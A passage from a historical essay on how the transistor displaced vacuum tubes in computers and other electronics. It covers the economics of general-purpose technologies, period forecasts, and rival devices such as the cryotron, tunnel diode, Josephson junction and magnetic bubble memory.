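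Designers of tube computers could use diodes too. SEAC, which the US National Bureau of Standards completed in 1950, had 10,500 germanium diodes and only 747 tubes, almost the same mix as TRADIC. Most of the drop from ENIAC's 17,468 tubes to several hundred amplifying devices therefore did not depend on the transistor. The transistor made it possible to put a computer of SEAC's general kind in an aircraft.

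Magnetic amplifiers competed with transistors to replace tubes in computers. They control a current by magnetizing a small core and, like transistors, need no heater. The computer maker Sperry Rand backed them, and *The Transistor*, a chapter in an online history of computer communications, quotes the company's 1956 announcement that they would make both tubes and transistors outmoded. Sperry Rand had agreed to build a very fast computer for a government laboratory in California for $2.85 million. It had to redesign the machine with transistors, delivered it two years late and spent $19 million. Its first transistor computer for general sale did not come out until December 1961. Eliminating the heater was a widely shared aim, and transistors achieved it while running faster than magnetic amplifiers.

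### When IBM changed over

IBM announced the 608 calculator, which had more than 3,000 transistors and no tubes, in 1955. According to IBM's *14K Days* (1984), a history of its Poughkeepsie laboratory, the 608 was half the size of its tube predecessors and needed a tenth of the power. The size fell much less than the power, presumably because the other components had not shrunk as much. According to Columbia University's *The IBM 7090*, the 608 was not a general-purpose stored-program computer. Operators set up its work on a plugboard. By 1957 IBM's policy was to announce no new commercial machine that relied mainly on tubes (History of Information reproduces the text).

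According to IBM's own history, the planners of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar network, asked for bids early in 1958 and would not consider tube computers. IBM won by supplying the tube-based 709 almost at once, so that programmers could start work, and promising a compatible transistor machine, the 7090, in a little over a year. It delivered the first two 7090s in November 1959. The Computer History Wiki's *IBM 7090* puts the announcement in December 1958. Robert Friedel's article in Invention & Technology says the 7090, a large general-purpose computer, was IBM's first transistorized machine and dates it to 1955. Friedel probably confused it with the 608, which IBM did announce that year.

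With the corrected date, IBM's first large transistor computer came eleven years after the transistor's announcement, not seven, and seven years after the first transistor hearing aid. The change was quick once it began. By 1960 most new computers used transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Inventing the Transistor*.

IBM's 7090 had 50,000 transistors, about as many as a SAGE computer had tubes. IBM shipped the hundredth 7090 in May 1961, eighteen months after the first, whereas the Air Force had equipped only a couple of dozen SAGE sites. Transistors made a computer with 50,000 devices a commercial product, though it still cost $2.9 million or more.

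### The tyranny of numbers

The number of connections also limited a computer of that size, and better transistors could not remove this limit. The 7090 contained 50,000 transistors, 125,000 resistors, more than 20 miles of wire and about 500,000 connection points. A transistor has three leads and a resistor has two, so these parts alone account for 3 × 50,000 + 2 × 125,000 = 400,000 connections.

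The best germanium transistors eventually failed less than once in 100 million hours. At that rate, a machine with 50,000 of them would lose one every 2,000 hours. For its 500,000 connections to fail no more often than that, each would have to last a billion hours on average. Such a machine was also hard to build. If one connection in 10,000 were bad, it would have 50 faults when workers first turned it on.

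Jack Morton, who still ran device development at Bell Labs, wrote in 1958 of a "tyranny of numbers". Engineers knew in principle how to build much larger digital systems, but these needed thousands or tens of thousands of devices, and somebody had to make, test and connect each one separately. Friedel notes that the largest computers had as many as 200,000 components by then, and that military and space planners wanted machines with millions.

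Transistors made possible the integrated circuit, which puts transistors, resistors and the connections between them on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built one from germanium in the summer of 1958, but had to put the components together by hand. In early 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild described a way to avoid the handwork. Hoerni's planar process left a layer of insulating oxide on the silicon. Noyce proposed laying a metal film over the oxide and etching it into wiring that would touch the silicon only through windows cut in the oxide. The same photographic steps that make the transistors could then make the connections on every chip on the slice at once.

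Putting many components on one chip greatly reduces the number of hand-made joints, because the number of outside leads grows much more slowly than the number of transistors inside. If engineers rebuilt the 7090 from chips that each held 10 transistors and 25 resistors and had 14 outside leads, they would need 5,000 chips and 70,000 joints instead of 400,000. With 1,000 transistors and 40 leads on each chip, they would need 50 chips and 2,000 joints.

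Morton himself was wary of putting many components on one chip, according to the historian Michael Riordan's *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip* (2006). One objection concerned yield, the share of chips that work. If each transistor is good with probability 0.9, a chip of 10 works 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the power 10), and a chip of 100 works about 3 times in 100,000. This calculation assumes that each added transistor brings its own fixed risk, but many defects are flaws scattered over the slice, so the risk depends largely on the chip's area. With an average of one fatal flaw per square centimeter, a chip of one hundredth of a square centimeter works 99 percent of the time, whether it holds ten transistors or a thousand. Manufacturers could therefore add transistors by making them smaller. Integrated circuits came to market in 1962, chips that stored a thousand bits followed by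 the end of the decade, and Intel introduced the first microprocessor in 1971.

### The single transistor as a last stage

Friedel concludes from this history that the single transistor was a transitional technology, the final stage of electronics built by joining separate components. The larger change came with the chip, whose form nobody could have predicted in 1948.

Hearing-aid makers and television designers replaced tubes with transistors one stage at a time. Even the IBM 7090 was logically a 709 with transistors in place of tubes, so programs customers had written for one ran on the other. The wiring still grew with the number of parts, as it had in ENIAC.

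The thesis fits less well with what individual transistors did for computers between 1955 and 1962. TRADIC could be used in places where a tube computer of similar ability hardly could have been. The chip also depended on the industry that grew up around individual transistors. Hoerni developed the planar process to make better individual transistors, and manufacturers used it to sell them by the hundreds of millions. Friedel is right about how engineers assembled circuits, but the physics of the transistor and much of its manufacturing method carried over to the chip. Wallace's remark came true in two steps, as individual transistors cut the heat and integrated circuits then removed most of the joints.

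### The theory of general-purpose technologies

Economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used semiconductors as a main example in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), the paper that gave the term its usual meaning. Their theory depends on innovational complementarity, which means that an improvement in the technology makes its users' own research more productive. A better transistor makes designing a better computer more worthwhile, and better computers enlarge the market for transistors, which makes improving transistors again more worthwhile.

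The loop can stall because the people who pay for an improvement do not collect all the gains. Suppose a better chip would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $60 million to computer makers and $60 million to radio makers. The total gain is $120 million, so the chip is worth developing. But if the chip maker can charge customers only half of what they gain, it earns $60 million and drops the project. Computer makers may also have to redesign their machines before they can use a new chip, and they will not do so until they are confident it is coming. If they hesitate, radio makers lose the better chip too. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that, left to the market, such technologies improve too little and too late, and that a large buyer who commits early can help.

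The US government was such a buyer. *The Transistor* reports that the government bought 38 percent of American semiconductors by value in 1955 and 48 percent in 1960, when total shipments were $542 million. The military also paid for TRADIC and placed the order that led IBM to start the 7090. These facts fit the theory, but they do not show how long private buyers would have waited without the government, and hearing-aid makers did not wait for it.

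### Why the gains came late

If a technology's benefits depend on further inventions by its users, those benefits will lag behind the technology. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

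David pointed to the electric motor. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts, so they gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then stop one machine without running the shafts for the rest, build lighter single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

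Putting a transistor in a tube's place was like putting a large motor on the old shafts, because the buyer got a better part but kept a system designed around the worse one. There was a similar delay in the telephone system. Mervin Kelly wrote in *The Transistor* in 1958 that the invention would affect transmission, switching, signaling and power throughout the telephone service. He had described electronic switching to Shockley in 1936, but the Bell System opened its first large electronic exchange for regular service only in 1965. Transistors controlled that exchange, but small metal contacts still carried the calls.

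American productivity growth eventually rose from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent between 1995 and 2004. The increase began almost half a century after the invention of the transistor and 24 years after the microprocessor. Many economists credited computers and chips with much of it, but it then faded.

Other economists doubt that the delay needs a special theory. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994) that computers were too small a part of the economy to have added much to growth. In standard growth accounting, an input adds its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. If computers account for 1 percent of national income and their quantity grows by 25 percent a year, they add only a quarter of a percentage point to growth. On this account, gains arrive when computers' share of income becomes large, whether or not users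 have reorganized anything.

Jack Triplett questioned comparing computers with electricity in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999). Computer prices fell far faster from the beginning than the price of electric power ever did, so the slow spread of electric motors may have little bearing on computers. The transistor is closer to the computer, since the price of a silicon transistor fell by 95 percent in eight years.

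The category of general-purpose technology is also loosely defined. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 such technologies over ten thousand years in *Economic Transformations* (2005), while other scholars' lists are much shorter. In *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), Alexander Field doubted that the label adds much to the study of particular inventions. Semiconductors easily fit the definition if they include the microprocessor, but the discrete transistor had reached only a handful of industries by 1955.

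*Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004), by Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas, measured how often later patents cited American companies' patents from the 1920s, and from how many fields. If the theory of general purpose technologies is right, electrical patents should have had an unusually broad influence. Instead, they received fewer citations than patents in other fields, and from a narrower range of industries. Patents are a rough guide, since a factory owner who rearranges machines around new motors may never file one. Still, electricity is a standard example of a general purpose technology, and the theory would have stronger support if electrical patents had shown the influence it predicts.

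The transistor's advantages did not count for much until people redesigned radios, computers and telephone exchanges to use it, and each redesign took years.

### Where tubes survive

The arithmetic that favors transistors in a computer matters much less when a machine needs only a few devices. Friedel lists undersea telephone cables among the jobs in which tubes fell short, yet the first transatlantic telephone cable, which opened in 1956, had about 300 tubes in amplifiers on the sea floor. To keep expected failures to no more than one in twenty years, the tubes would have needed an average life of over 50 million hours each. Engineers chose conservative tubes with a long record over newer, less familiar transistors, and the cable stayed in service until 1978.

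Tubes also keep an advantage at high power. American radio amateurs may transmit with 1,500 watts, and some still use a single large tube to do it. Loukides (2024) explains in *Vacuum Tubes and Transistors* that about the only way to damage such a tube is to melt its insides, while a transistor can be destroyed if it exceeds its limits for a millionth of a second. A transistor may have to shed 500 watts from an area the size of a dime, or about 200 watts per square centimeter, which takes a copper spreader, a large heat sink and several fans. A tube needs only one fan because it sheds heat from a much larger surface that can safely run much hotter. The transistor's small size let engineers pack thousands of them into a computer, but it is a handicap when a single device has to handle all the power.

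Some radars, broadcast transmitters and communications satellites still use specialized tubes. The most common tube still in use is the magnetron, which generates microwaves. Engineers developed it for radar during the Second World War, and it now heats the food in most microwave ovens.

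## What people predicted at the time

The day after Bell Labs announced the transistor, the New York Times mentioned it on page 46, at the end of a column of radio news. The notice took up four and a half inches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Been 40 Years Since the Age of Transistors Was Quietly Launched*. It described a device with "several applications in radio where a vacuum tube ordinarily is employed", as quoted by the IT History Society.

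The reporter described the evidence fairly and made no forecast. He had seen a device that nobody could buy yet, that amplified less than a tube and that delivered 25 milliwatts to a loudspeaker. Writers still usually fault the editors for underplaying the news. The Old Calculator Museum's *Introduction of the Transistor*, for example, remarks that the editors would have put it on the front page had they known what was coming.

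The Madison Eagle, Bell Labs' local paper in New Jersey, put the transistor on its front page that day, under a headline saying it could revolutionize radio. Blattenberger's *1st Newspaper Appearance of Transistor Invention Announcement* lists the other front-page stories, which included a body in a drain and a lawyer's $50 fine. The headline began "Local Man Invents New Device", so the editors may have run the story mainly because the inventor was local.

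Specialist magazines were better informed about the transistor. QST told radio amateurs that an oscillating crystal had once been a joke, like striped paint or a left-handed monkey wrench. Radio-Craft ran the headline "Eclipse of the Radio Tube", and its writer said the implications would be "staggering" once the device left the laboratory. According to Invention & Technology, the low power consumption impressed the writer most, because the transistor had no cathode to heat. The writer was right to emphasize power, since savings on batteries sold the first transistor hearing aids.

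Time's *Little Brain Cell*, from July 1948, guessed that the transistor's first practical use would be amplifying telephone signals. The telephone system was an early user, but its first transistor equipment to attract notice helped customers dial their own long-distance calls.

Some companies acted on their forecasts. RCA, a leading tube maker, wrote in its report for 1947 that it hoped one day to do in solid materials what it had done with radio tubes. In 1948 its laboratory devoted three of its eight new applied research projects to crystal amplifiers, according to *RCA History*. Jerome Kurshan, who came from the tube research group, recalled dropping his work when he heard about the transistor.

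### Donald Fink's change of mind

The most detailed early forecast appeared in the trade magazine Electronics in September 1948, signed with the initials D.G.F. and F.H.R. The first initials are those of Donald G. Fink, who was editor-in-chief of Electronics from November 1946 until 1952, according to a biography in the April 1956 journal of the Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE).

Fink and Rockett wrote that the transistor would "undoubtedly" replace tubes in a wide range of uses. They named hearing aids, personal radios and, as an extreme case, large computers, where designers could pack many transistors into a small space because transistors have no heater. Wallace's argument about computers was in print within three months of the announcement. Transistors were used in hearing aids by 1952, personal radios by 1954 and large computers by the late 1950s.

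Fink and Rockett also expected transistors to become cheaper than comparable tubes, because makers would not have to pump out a vacuum and could mechanize production as the tube industry had over forty years. Transistors did become cheaper, though it took more than a decade. Their worst mistake was expecting transistors to last many thousands of hours because the device was simple and sturdy.

By 1953 Fink had become director of research at Philco, and Time's *Problem Child* reported his doubts. He asked whether the germanium transistor was a "pimpled adolescent" with a future or had already "arrived at maturity, full of languor". Fink said that most experts, himself included, had been wrong to believe that it would eventually do anything as well as a tube. Moisture had turned out to damage the transistors. Wires broke away from crystals lying undisturbed in cotton wool, and the germanium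 sometimes changed its behavior for no apparent reason.

Fink was too hard on his earlier self. The 1948 article set out the limits of transistors in power, frequency and noise, and did not claim that they would do everything. It was wrong about reliability, which nobody could judge from a drawing of the device.

His doubts came at about the time engineers found the main cause of the unexplained failures. According to the IRE journal, an investigation around 1953 traced them to water vapor on the crystal's surface, which sealed cases could keep out. Sales then grew more than tenfold by 1956.

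Fink returned to the subject in April 1956 with "Transistors versus Vacuum Tubes", in the IRE journal, which he now edited. According to the issue's introduction, he compared what each device could do at the time and, separately, which of its traits were inherent. Separating the two makes the comparison more useful, since buyers care about current performance and forecasters about inherent traits.

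The same issue reported that even sealed transistors deteriorated in severe tests. Water vapor and oxygen have roughly opposite effects on the crystal, and prolonged heat drives off one of them, after which the other does damage. Baking the transistor in a vacuum prevented this. A month later Dukat declared that the early reliability problems were over, which was true for ordinary uses but premature for uses at high temperatures.

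### Would transistors replace tubes?

*Transistor Boom Begins after Engineers Abandon Cat Whiskers* (Scientific American, August 1951) made the most confident prediction: "it seems certain that transistors will replace vacuum tubes in almost every application". This forecast relied largely on the new junction transistor, which was still slow. It came true, but only because engineers later made junction transistors tens of thousands of times faster, which nobody in 1951 had shown was possible.

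In April 1952 the editor of *Radio & Television News* called it "highly improbable" that the transistor would eventually replace the tube (Reed, 1952, *The Amazing Transistor*). Yet he expected it to replace tubes completely in computers, foresaw its use in guided missiles, and saw every reason to think that its frequency response would improve. Most of these specific forecasts were right, but he was wrong that tubes would survive more generally. He gave no reason for that prediction, though he had described transistors as essentially low-power devices, and their power handling also improved.

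Others expected transistors to replace tubes in some uses but not all. Lee de Forest, who invented the triode, thought transistors would take over hearing aids and calculating machines, while tubes would stay indispensable for some purposes, especially those that needed larger voltages. In *The Future of the Transistor* (1952), he also admitted to feeling like an "incompetent and short-sighted" prophet. Gernsback (1953), in *Transistor Transition*, and Oliver (1953), in *Transistors Making Transition From Lab to Commercial Use*, likewise thought that tubes would never disappear entirely. They have been right so far, since microwave ovens and some transmitters still use tubes. But the forecast was safe, because it would have held whether tubes kept half of their market or a hundredth of it.

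Doremus (1952), a Motorola engineer, told Chicago engineers in *The Transistor—Successor to the Vacuum Tube?* that transistors could do a better job than tubes up to 30 MHz, within their limits of power and temperature. In his table, only point-contact transistors reached 30 MHz, and their noise figure was 45 dB, worse than the 10 to 30 dB of tubes. Junction transistors had a noise figure of 15 dB but stopped at 3 to 5 MHz. His claim combined the best qualities of the two types, which no transistor on sale offered together. Morton, who warned against combining them this way, put the frequency limit nearer 1 MHz that year.

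Some people remained skeptical of transistors for a long time. In *Tubes or transistors*, Moe (1960), an engineer at General Electric, blamed the talk of early replacement partly on the enthusiasm of new semiconductor firms. He was right about the near future, since most television makers still used tubes in 1965.

### Which uses would come first

Forecasts of particular uses were more accurate than forecasts of total replacement. In March 1953 Oliver expected portable radios to be the next civilian product after hearing aids, followed by home radios, television sets and much smaller computers. Computers and car radios came before television, but the rest of his order was about right. He also reported the industry's main reservation, that nobody had yet solved mass production.

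Histories of the transistor often quote Shockley as calling it the ideal nerve cell for electronic brains. In February 1952, Time reported that engineers could in theory build transistors almost as small as neurons and several thousand times faster. The magazine said a machine made of them might outcalculate "a regiment of Einsteins" and still fit in one room. The forecast about computers was right, but transistors could not be made that small as long as workers had to pick up and wire each one.

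Predictions that month were also optimistic about the transistor's life, which Time put at 90,000 hours for some types. De Forest had assumed it would last forever and suggested transistors for a transatlantic cable, until the head of the cable company told him that nobody knew how long they lasted. The engineers who built the 1956 cable used tubes.

The title of Francis Bello's March 1953 article in Fortune, "The Year of the Transistor", was a forecast. Lund (2023) summarizes the article in *A Technological Appendix to Postblogging Technology, March 1953*. Bello named Germanium Products, a small New York company that supplied Sonotone, as the largest producer, though Burgess names Raytheon in his history. Lund's figure for Germanium Products' output, 250,000 transistors a month, cannot be right, because the whole industry sold only 1.3 million in 1954. The company's Irving Weiss complained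 to the magazine that his large competitors employed "too many longhaired boys" and lacked common sense. He was wrong about what the business would need, because purer crystals, diffusion and the planar process came from trained chemists and physicists. Lund could find almost no trace of Germanium Products.

Bello's title was right for hearing aids but wrong for the rest of electronics, which still ran on tubes.

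In *Stereatronics*, a Collier's article, Cornelius Ryan (1954) made many predictions, some right and others wrong. He expected computers the size of a couple of filing cabinets, television screens thin enough to hang on a wall, and one computer running a hundred factory machines. He also expected a washing machine that would shake out dirt with a vibrating solid, and rooms lit by the whole surface of the ceiling. He grouped every useful solid under one invented name, as if they would all progress together. On 3 September 1954 he wrote that pocket radios were still some years away, but Regency announced one the next month.

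### Prices and quantities

Several forecasts included numbers, so the later sales figures can test them.

| Forecast | Source and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A transistor would cost no more to make than a diode selling at $0.53 to $1.20 | Fink and Rockett, September 1948 | Over $8 in 1953; germanium average below $1.20 only in 1961 |
| 30 million transistors a year "in a few years" | Time, March 1956 | 28.7 million in 1957, 47.1 million in 1958 |
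| 1956 sales could double, to about 7.3 million | Dukat, May 1956 | About 13 million |
| 26, 59 and 125 million in 1957, 1958 and 1959 | Industry spokesmen, 1957 | 28.7, 47.1 and 82.3 million |

Fink and Rockett based their price on a device with one metal point, which was much easier to make than a transistor with two. The forecasts in Time's *The Mighty Mite* (1956) and by Dukat were too cautious. The spokesmen quoted by Radio-Electronics (1957) were too optimistic. They assumed that sales would keep more than doubling every year, but sales grew by 64 percent in 1958, a recession year, and by 75 percent in 1959.

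Dukat's best-known error was his 1956 prediction that silicon transistors would always cost more than germanium ones "unless someone finds a way to purify silicon cheaply". The two purified materials cost about the same, but manufacturers could recover germanium waste for very little, while recovering silicon waste cost as much as starting again. He therefore doubted that silicon would be used much in home electronics.

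The average silicon transistor still cost more than the average germanium one in 1965, but the gap had narrowed a great deal. If both prices had kept falling at their 1965 rates, silicon would have become cheaper in 1967. Silicon later replaced germanium almost everywhere. Dukat's argument depended on how much material each finished transistor used. The planar process made large numbers of transistors on one slice, so material cost mattered much less.

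Dukat could have foreseen part of this. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor* reports that Calvin Fuller of Bell Labs was diffusing impurities into silicon by early 1954. Dukat understood diffusion well and correctly predicted that it would make germanium transistors faster than tubes, but he did not treat it as a way to make transistors cheaply. The protective oxide that gave silicon its decisive advantage was not public until 1960.

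### What people could see before 1956

A careful reader of the trade press could have noticed several signs:

- The transistor had no heater. This was obvious in 1948, and no improvement in tubes could match it. Magnetic amplifiers had the same advantage, however, so it was not enough to pick the winner.
- Engineers kept tracing faults to materials and handling. Oliver blamed the high price on purifying the germanium and on tedious assembly, since the metal in each transistor cost almost nothing. Moisture had a similar remedy in better cases. Faults like these can yield to better manufacturing, though nobody could tell how quickly.
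- Some buyers had good reasons to pay more. Fink and Rockett named hearing aids four years before Sonotone sold one with a transistor. By 1956 Time could report that transistors in a jet fighter cost ten times as much as tubes but saved about $50,000 in cooling equipment and the structure to carry it.
- The price was falling quickly, to about $2 by 1956.
- Many companies were investing. Doremus counted five manufacturers in January 1952, and Oliver reported 38 licensees fourteen months later. This is the weakest sign, because companies also crowd into technologies that fail.

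The chip was much harder to foresee. When Irving Wolff of RCA described the pocket radio of the future to Ryan in 1954, he imagined a plastic plate with printed lines for the wiring and bumps for the solid devices, which was still a circuit of separate parts, only smaller. Geoffrey Dummer, who worked on radar for the British government, came closer in 1952 when he suggested that a whole circuit might be made as a solid block without connecting wires. But he could not say how to build one, and an investor who read him would not have known whom to back.

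### Which forecasts survive

The surviving forecasts make people at the time look more perceptive than they were. Hobbyists and historians reprint old articles about the transistor because it succeeded, and they have less reason to reprint equally confident ones about its rivals. In *Microtubes* (November 1947), published a month before Bell Labs first demonstrated the transistor to its executives, Hugo Gernsback hailed a vacuum tube the size of a grain of rice as a new milestone in electronics. He wrote about transistors in much the same tone in 1953.

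On the same page as its summary of Fink's article, the April 1956 IRE journal introduced the cryotron, a switch made of superconducting wire that works only near absolute zero. The editors wrote that it might be of major importance, but computers never came to depend on it.

Memory also biases the record, and not only in Ross's account of Wallace's remark. Shockley described Kelly's 1936 hopes for electronic switching in a lecture twenty years later, after winning a Nobel Prize for the transistor. The engineer who said the transistor of 1949 "didn't seem like anything very revolutionary to me" was also speaking years later, when being modest about it made a good story. Articles from the time are better evidence, and they show that well-informed people disagreed considerably. In 1952 the inventor of the triode, the editor of a leading radio magazine and a Motorola engineer all studied the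 transistor closely and reached three different conclusions about its future.

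## How often poor first versions go on to matter

Many devices that later changed an industry had a poor first version, and so did many that are now forgotten. Finding out how much a poor start reveals requires comparing the two groups, but most histories of invention cover only the winners, a bias they share with reprinted forecasts.

### Korzekwa's patterns

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2 February 2022), Rick Korzekwa argued that the first version of a major new capability is almost always terrible, and that improvement then usually speeds up. He counted the transistor among such advances. The essay drew on his research at AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies partly to help forecast AI.

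The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. Sailing ships had taken roughly 300 years to double their average crossing speed, and steamships then doubled theirs in about 50. The first Atlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took a day to carry a message of a few hundred characters, often stopped working, and failed for good after three weeks. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin made too little to save the first patient.

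The first laser, in 1960, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. From 1800 to 1945, the highest intensity of artificial light had doubled about every ten years. After 1960, it doubled about every six months for over 15 years, a roughly billionfold increase.

Korzekwa's explanation is that the easiest way to show that a device works is to ignore everything the demonstration does not need. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser while his competitors pursued designs that were more obviously useful but much harder to get right. The first version therefore has many faults that are easy to find, which people can start fixing once they have something to test.

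Korzekwa also gave counterexamples. The first atomic bomb worked as a weapon because its builders, who needed one quickly, in secret and with very little material, solved many practical problems before testing anything. He thought that without those constraints a useless test device would probably have come first. A reader who commented on the essay disagreed, arguing that the hardest part was obtaining enough fissile material. Computing is an exception to the pattern of progress speeding up. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and related trends have stayed smooth through major changes in the underlying technology.

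Korzekwa's essay describes four patterns, and he estimated a chance of about 50 percent that at least one is mostly wrong. If the four were independent and equally likely to be wrong, each would have about a 16 percent chance of being mostly wrong. He considered the pattern that progress speeds up less reliable than the pattern that first versions are poor.

Korzekwa also warned that most of his cases started as candidates for sudden jumps in progress, suggested by members of the public, and that the research favored those with a clear numerical measure. One commenter objected that guns, computers and cell phones had developed without such jumps, so the lessons might not apply to technologies like them. Korzekwa called the objection "basically right" in the discussion reproduced with the AI Impacts essay. He added that two of his cases, penicillin and the Haber process for making fertilizer,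 had turned out not to be jumps by the project's own narrow definition.

For anyone judging a new device, a bigger gap is that the sample includes only successes, the same problem Danneels found in Christensen's cases. That is reasonable in an essay about how major advances happen, but it leaves out the poor first versions that failed.

### What a poor start is worth as evidence

An example with invented numbers shows why the failures must be counted too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies go on to matter and 900 do not, and that 95 percent of the successes and 97 percent of the failures had poor first versions. Then 95 successes and 873 failures began badly, so a technology with a poor first version has a 95 in 968 chance of success, or 9.8 percent. The chance for all 1,000 technologies is 10 percent, so in this example a poor first version is almost no evidence of whether a technology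 will succeed.

A skeptic who dismisses a device because it is worse than the established one must be assuming that successes rarely begin badly. If only 20 of every 100 successes had begun badly, then 20 of 893 poor starters would have succeeded, or 2.2 percent, and the skeptic would be right to lose interest. Korzekwa's cases are good evidence against that assumption. They raise the estimate from about 2 percent to nearly 10 percent, but they cannot raise it above 10.

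The early transistor shows that a weak first version can succeed, but it gives no reason to expect that another weak device will. A reason would be a feature that is common among successes and uncommon among failures. If 80 of every 100 successes had the feature and only 20 of every 100 failures did, finding it in a new device would raise the chance of success from 10 percent to 31 percent. Identifying such a feature requires studying failures as well as successes.

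### Rivals of the transistor

Electronics has well-documented cases of poor first versions, because engineers spent decades trying to replace the silicon transistor or the memory chips made from it. Like the transistor of 1948, five of the candidate replacements were clearly ahead on a few measures and behind on others that mattered.

| Device | Led on | Trailed on | Main years of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
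| Cryotron | Size, power | Speed; needed liquid helium | 1955–65 |
| Tunnel diode | Speed, power, size | Gain; separation of input from output | 1958 into the 1960s |
| Josephson junction | Speed, power | Memory circuits; needed liquid helium | 1964–83 at IBM |
| Magnetic bubble memory | Keeping data without power | Speed; later, capacity and price | 1969–86 |
| Gallium arsenide transistor | Speed | Cost, ease of manufacture | 1970s–90s |

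Some metals become superconductors when they are cold enough and lose all electrical resistance. *The Cryotron*, a memorandum Dudley Buck wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in August 1955, described a switch, the cryotron, that used this effect. Buck wound fine niobium wire around an inch of tantalum wire and put both in liquid helium, about 4 degrees above absolute zero. A small current in the winding created a magnetic field that restored the tantalum's resistance and so shut off a larger current. He estimated that a large computer made of cryotrons would fit in one cubic foot and use half a watt, not counting the refrigeration. He admitted that the device was "far slower than vacuum tubes and transistors".

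He had good reason to expect the cryotron to get faster. For a given current gain, its switching delay falls with the square of the wire's diameter, so a wire a tenth as thick should switch 100 times as fast. Thinning the base of a junction transistor speeds it up by the same square law. An engineer who backed the transistor because it had room to improve could have backed the cryotron for the same reason.

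*Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) reports that IBM had about 100 people working on a superconducting computer by the end of 1956. The US National Security Agency paid for much of the research. Engineers had to build cryotrons from thin films to make them small, but could not make the insulating layers reliably. In the fall of 1962, a circuit of about 30 cryotrons was a good result. Measurements at about the same time showed that some thin-film cryotrons were up to 100 times slower than expected, because the boundary between the superconducting and normal regions moved slowly through the metal. Buck had considered a similar delay in the reverse change but had not expected it to matter much.

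IBM then aimed for cheap memory instead of speed, and gave up in early 1965. General Electric had stopped a few years earlier. Mody (2016), in *Between research and development*, quotes a General Electric engineer who expected the work to end once he understood that silicon circuits could work in large arrays at room temperature.

Leo Esaki of Sony announced the tunnel diode at a conference in June 1958. In an ordinary diode the current rises with the voltage, but in a tunnel diode it rises to a peak, falls over a range of voltages and then rises again, so a simple circuit can rest in either of two states. William Shockley, who chaired the conference, predicted that computers would use the device extensively. According to the Computer History Museum's *1958*, Shockley had discouraged the young Robert Noyce from pursuing a similar idea two years earlier.

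Tunnel diodes, also called Esaki diodes, switched 10 to 100 times faster than the fastest transistor on sale, according to Electronics World's *Tunnel Diodes* (1959). In February 1960, more than 3,100 engineers and physicists attended a conference in Philadelphia where 10 of the 43 papers were about the tunnel diode. Electronic Design's *Wide Application of Esaki Diode Near* recalls the magazine's report that computer makers had crash programs under way and designers were asking "Transistors or Esaki diodes?" just as they had once asked "Tubes or transistors?"

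Nearly a decade after its announcement, the tunnel diode was used in microwave oscillators and amplifiers and almost nowhere else. *Tunnel Diodes* (Electronics World, 1969) put 1968 sales at $4.5 million. Ten years after the transistor was announced, its annual sales were about $113 million in 1958 dollars.

A Josephson junction is a pair of superconductors separated by an insulating film so thin that current crosses it without any voltage, up to a critical value. Above that value a voltage appears, so the junction can serve as a switch. In 1966 Juri Matisoo of IBM demonstrated one that switched in less than a billionth of a second. By about 1980 IBM's circuits had delays as short as 13 trillionths of a second, up to 75 times shorter. The junction still failed as a computer technology, so rapid improvement after a poor first version does not guarantee success.

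In 1980 an IBM committee estimated that Josephson chips might someday be three to six times as fast as silicon chips that used the same power. At the end of that year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the Josephson program. Joseph Logue, one of the three dissenters, thought bad management might be to blame for the program's problems and got two years to try again. Mody estimates that the program at its peak involved about 125 people and cost about $20 million a year, a quarter of it from the NSA, and that the total cost was about a quarter of a billion dollars in 2016 money.

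Logue's team built a small production line that met most of its targets, but nobody could design a dependable fast memory chip. In the logic circuits, a gate running at high speed also occasionally failed to reset between steps. By 1983 the expected lead over silicon had shrunk to a factor of about three and seemed likely to shrink further. IBM cancelled the program on 23 September. A Japanese government project that ran until 1989 came to the same conclusion.

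Another of Korzekwa's patterns is that experts disagree about which methods will work right up to the moment of success. IBM's experts disagreed about Josephson computers for years, and the project failed. Expert disagreement, like a poor start, seems to be common in both successes and failures.

In magnetic bubble memory, Bell Labs stored each bit as a tiny magnetized spot in a thin film and moved the spots past a reader. The data survived when the power went off, unlike data in ordinary memory chips. By the mid-1970s nearly every major electronics company was interested, and the Computer History Museum's *Innovative Ideas & Stepping Stones Part I* estimates the research spending at $1 billion.

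Makers of bubble memory were competing with memory chips and magnetic disks, both of which were improving quickly. Lo-tech's *Shugart and the Bubble*, a hobbyist's history, compares an Intel bubble board of about 1980 with a small hard disk of the same period. The disk held ten times as much in about three times the space, and delivered data ten times as fast. Texas Instruments, National Semiconductor and Rockwell all left the business in 1981, and Intel sold its bubble division in 1986, according to ChipsEtc's *Texas Instruments bubble memory module (1977)*.

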